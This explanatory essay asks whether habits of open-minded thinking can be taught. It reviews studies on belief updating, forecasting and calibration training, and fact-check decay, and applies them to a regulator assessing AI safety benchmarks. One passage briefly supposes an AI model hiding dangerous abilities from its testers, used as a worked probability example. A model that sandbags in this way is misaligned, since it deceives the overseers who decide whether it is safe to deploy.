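People may also have different beliefs in mind when they respond to the same statement. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, give the example of the statement that people should always revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. A secular person may think of a preference for Pepsi over Coke and agree, while a religious person may think of God and disagree. Stanovich and Toplak helped write such statements and suspect that their own secular outlook kept them from noticing the problem for years.

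The definition of humility includes the word "appropriate", but on the questionnaire more doubt always earns a higher score. Someone who questions all her opinions, including the well-supported ones, would score very well. The review *Developing intellectual humility* (2026) discusses the related problem that researchers treat humility both as a virtue and as a trait that people have more or less of.

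According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who score high on questionnaires about actively open-minded thinking make fewer of the standard reasoning errors and are less likely to believe in superstitions and conspiracy theories. But the scores don't predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to search for and interpret evidence in favour of what one wants to be true, even though that is the error actively open-minded thinking is mainly supposed to prevent.

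Erceg and colleagues developed a test based on everyday situations instead. In one, you have four days to answer a job offer that pays 10% more than your current one. You can accept at once, ask an acquaintance who works there, or spend the time researching the organisation. Because a quick decision also has advantages, it is harder to answer by reciting an ideal. However, people still only report what they would do.

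### How to tell whether a regulator's habits have changed

Suppose a regulator relies on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions for testing AI models. She learns that the questions have leaked onto the internet, so models may have memorised the answers during training, and she rightly stops trusting the scores. A month later, a developer shows her a good result on another benchmark, and she accepts it without asking whether those questions have leaked too. She has corrected her belief about one benchmark but hasn't formed the habit of checking benchmarks for leaks.

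If her disposition had changed, she would pass three tests:

- **Transfer.** She would look for flaws in benchmarks that nobody had warned her about, and in other kinds of evidence, such as a company's staff survey.
- **Even-handedness.** She would check a result she had hoped for as carefully as one she disliked. If she worries about AI and examines only the benchmarks that make models look safe, she has found a new way to protect her opinion.
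- **Persistence.** She would still do this a year later without a reminder.

Becoming more suspicious in general isn't enough. Suppose she judges ten benchmarks, of which seven are reliable. She is right about seven if she trusts them all, and about three if the leak makes her distrust them all. If she checks each one, catches two of the three unreliable ones and wrongly rejects one reliable one, she is right about eight.

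### How far people move when they see evidence

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by giving people evidence and measuring how far their beliefs move. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) did this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. Members of the team disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people with extreme views are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, including self-reported humility, but measuring how far beliefs move in response to evidence was the only one they all accepted.

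Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence for them, and then rated their accuracy again. Each statement had a counterpart that suited the other political side. For example, some people read that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups, and others read that Democrats are more intolerant of opposing political attitudes.

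| | Study 1 (2,455 people) | Study 2 (3,726 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated the statement more accurate afterwards | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Didn't change their rating | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| Rated it less accurate | 18–25% | 11–17% |
| Average rise among liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average rise among conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |

(The ranges cover the different topics.)

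Most people therefore moved in the direction of the evidence. Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, and people with extreme views slightly less than moderates, but the differences were tiny. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more extreme moved at most about 1.5 points less. ISSEP's *Facts Won't Save Us* describes another experiment, by Kossowska and colleagues, in which people near the political extremes also changed their beliefs least.

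About a quarter of the variation in how far people moved came from differences between individuals. Roughly speaking, this means that someone's movement on one topic has a correlation of 0.25 with the same person's movement on another. So some people do update more readily than others, but one topic is a poor guide to who they are. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n topics, which is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people:

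reliability = 0.25n ÷ (1 + 0.25(n − 1))

The reliability is 0.5 with three topics and reaches 0.8, a common standard for such measures, with twelve. An agency would therefore need to test one regulator on about twelve topics to find out whether she had become more open-minded, though it could compare large groups with fewer.

Stanovich and Toplak give another reason to test several topics. In the research they review, people who show strong myside bias on one topic don't tend to show it on others, and some beliefs produce much more of it than others. They think the bias is strongest for convictions, the beliefs people are emotionally committed to. A regulator might change her mind easily about a benchmark but hardly at all about whether AI could cause human extinction.

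A larger change in belief isn't always better, though. Someone who moves 80 points after reading one paragraph counts as very flexible in these studies, but she may be gullible if Bayes' rule would justify a smaller change. Bowes and colleagues had no independently correct answers, so they couldn't tell which she was. They also didn't ask people again later, so the studies don't show whether the new beliefs lasted.

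### Training people to forecast

Forecasts eventually have a right answer, so researchers can check whether training makes people more accurate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years. Some forecasters were consistently better than others. Open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did cognitive ability, political knowledge and training.

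The best-known training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in US government forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The project spent less than an hour teaching randomly chosen volunteers to start from how often similar events happen, average independent evidence, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four tournaments and kept their lead for most of a year.

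The project used the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it equals 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.18. A 10% improvement would lower that to 0.162, the score for a forecast of about 71.5%. The gain on any one forecast is small, but the forecasters made it across a wide range of political and economic questions, and the score penalises both too much confidence and too little.

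However, forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when. Forecasting an election the day before the vote is easier than forecasting it three months earlier. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. When they controlled for these choices, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or reversed.

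This may underrate the training. Returning to a question when there is news is a good habit, and if the training encouraged it, controlling for it removes part of the training's effect. But a habit of picking easy questions wouldn't help a regulator who can't choose which models to assess. Mellers describes a joint project on the dispute in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*.

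People can also seem to learn better judgement when they have only become less confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three- to four-hour commercial course. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They also judged whether statements comparing two cities were true and said how sure they were.

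Before the course, the analysts' ranges were too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence, and the course helped. But they were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and they became more so afterwards. The analysts who improved most on one task weren't especially likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident but no better at judging what they knew. The study had no control group, and because most analysts took the second test within five days, it can't show how long the change lasts.

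Other trials of similar training have had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), 153 business students made 52 American football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training modestly improved their accuracy, which suggests that they could apply it to a subject it hadn't covered, although the study was exploratory. But Martin and Mandel (2025) found in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* that neither of two kinds of feedback helped. People who scored higher for actively open-minded thinking were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve any faster. Choosing open-minded people for a job may therefore be easier than training people to be open-minded.

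### Teaching humility and open-mindedness

Mahjabin and Baten tried to raise intellectual humility directly. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a 12-minute conversation with an AI model about humility or about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. People in the humility group explained what humility means, applied it to a situation and then gave their own examples, while the model questioned them about their answers.

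Scores on the seven-point scale rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the other group. The 0.19-point difference was still there two weeks later among the 346 people who answered again. Mahjabin and Baten report effect sizes of 0.46 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, and call them moderate. Judging from the published figures, however, the 0.46 appears to be the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in score. Divided by the standard deviation of their initial scores, the effect is only about 0.25. About 15% of the humility group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 5% of the other group.

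The larger problem is that the conversation showed people which answers to the questionnaire were desirable. The model's instructions were to promote awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs, which are the same three things the questionnaire covers. People who had discussed them for 12 minutes could easily have remembered the desirable answers two weeks later, while people who had discussed cats and dogs had no such hint. Mahjabin and Baten reply that behaviour is also hard to interpret, because someone may listen politely to an opponent out of humility or only to avoid an argument. That is true, but it is a reason to measure several kinds of behaviour rather than rely on self-reports.

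A few minutes of instruction can change what people do on at least one occasion. *Motivating Open-Mindedness and Intellectual Humility in Adolescence* describes a randomised experiment with 392 high school students. Those who did a five-minute exercise that appealed to their values read more about the view they opposed than the control group did. What students read is better evidence than their answers to a questionnaire, but reading more about one issue doesn't show a habit that would carry over to other issues.

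Other attempts did little or nothing:

- *Randomized Controlled Trial of Interventions to Promote Intellectual Humility* compared three exercises for students with a control condition and found no significant effect on humility, tolerance or wisdom.
- Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues, in *Can reasoning make you humble?*, had people take tests of their knowledge, which raised humility in two studies, but only slightly.
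- Mahjabin and Baten mention a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp that didn't reliably raise students' humility.

Longer teaching therefore doesn't guarantee a larger effect. The 12-minute chat may have done better than the longer programmes because it closely matched the questionnaire, rather than because of its design.

### How quickly corrections fade

The effects of correcting a single belief can also be narrow and short-lived. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* reports experiments in the United States, Britain and Canada in which fact-checks reduced the false beliefs they targeted, especially among the people most likely to hold them. But the fact-checks hardly affected the accuracy of related beliefs. In the two countries where the researchers surveyed people repeatedly, the improvement didn't last, even when people saw fact-checks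 more than once.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* studied this fading in two experiments with 6,983 people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, which seems to summarise the same research, says the effect weakens about five to seven days after people see a fact-check. It recommends short reminders to consider whether claims are accurate, which are easier to send than the whole correction.

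The effect of a correction can last. The conversations about conspiracy theories still had an effect after two months, perhaps because they were tailored to each person. A correction can also fade because people go back to the source that misled them, as most of the Fox News viewers did.

The fading of a correction matters more the longer a person has to wait before acting on it. A regulator who learns on Monday that a benchmark has leaked, and decides on Thursday whether to approve a model, needs to remember the leak for only three days. Her agency can also add the benchmark to a list of tests it no longer accepts, so that its staff don't have to remember the leak. A voter who reads a fact-check two months before an election has to remember it until then, without a similar list to rely on.

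### Accurate beliefs without good habits, and good habits without accurate beliefs

A person can drop a false belief just by trusting someone. Suppose the regulator stops using the leaked benchmark because her agency's chief scientist told her to. Her belief is now accurate, but she would have believed him just as readily if he had been wrong. Trusting him can still be reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything, and if he is usually right about benchmarks, she will make fewer mistakes by following him than by judging them herself. But her accuracy now depends on his.

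A person with excellent habits of thought can also hold false beliefs. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013) found that actively open-minded people made better estimates because they gathered more information. Gathering more information helps only if the available information is good. A regulator who reads every published evaluation of a model will still be misled if the developer published only the favourable ones.

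A bad starting assumption can have the same effect. Suppose a model is hiding dangerous abilities from its testers, and the regulator starts with a 1% credence that it is. She then reads three independent reports, each four times as likely if the model is hiding abilities as if it isn't. Her odds should go from 1:99 to 64:99, a credence of 39%. She has updated correctly on the evidence and still thinks the model is probably not hiding anything. Even superforecasters underestimated AI progress. A colleague who believes every alarming story would be right about this model but wrong about many others.

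Good habits of thought don't necessarily lead people to agree, either. Stanovich and Toplak describe a study by Kahan and Corbin in which liberals and conservatives who scored high for actively open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. A later study didn't find this, but it also didn't find that high scorers disagreed less. So if two people who seem open-minded disagree about AI risk, we can't conclude that one of them is only pretending.

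### Whether to teach habits or supply facts

The main argument for teaching habits is that they could prevent errors nobody has identified yet. AI also changes so fast that a fact about this year's models may not be true of next year's, but the habit of asking whether test questions have leaked would still be useful.

Suppose the regulator will see five unreliable benchmarks over the next few years, and experts have found the flaw in only one. Telling her about it would prevent one mistake. Training that raised her chance of noticing each flaw by 10 percentage points would prevent half a mistake on average. If there were fifty unreliable benchmarks, the warning would still prevent one mistake, but the training would prevent five on average. The case for training is therefore strongest in new fields, where experts have found few of the errors.

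However, nobody has shown that training can produce even that 10-point gain in people who assess AI. The gains in forecasting were small and are disputed, and the gains in humility may not appear in practice. Training could also fail on the subjects where it is most needed, if people abandon good general habits when they hold a strong conviction. And if training mostly makes people doubtful, as it did with the intelligence analysts, a regulator may start to reject sound benchmarks along with bad ones.

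Correcting a false belief is faster than changing a habit of thought, and the result is easier to check. It takes a minute to tell a regulator that a benchmark has leaked, and anyone can find out the next day whether she still relies on it. She doesn't have to become a better thinker or agree that she needs to.

But somebody has to find the flaw before they can tell her about it, and the fact-checks suggest that she won't apply the lesson to related cases without help. She also has to trust whoever tells her. If developers are her main source, she will probably hear about flaws in their rivals' favourite benchmarks sooner than flaws in their own. An agency can reduce this problem by using several independent sources, but it will still miss any flaw that none of them has found.

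An agency could find out whether training is worthwhile by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. A year later, it would give all the reviewers a dozen reports on unfamiliar benchmarks. Some benchmarks would be sound and others would have a planted flaw, and half of each kind would have results that the reviewers would like. If the trained reviewers found more of the flaws than the untrained ones, both when they liked the results and when they didn't, and rejected no more of the sound benchmarks, the agency would have good evidence that their habits had changed.
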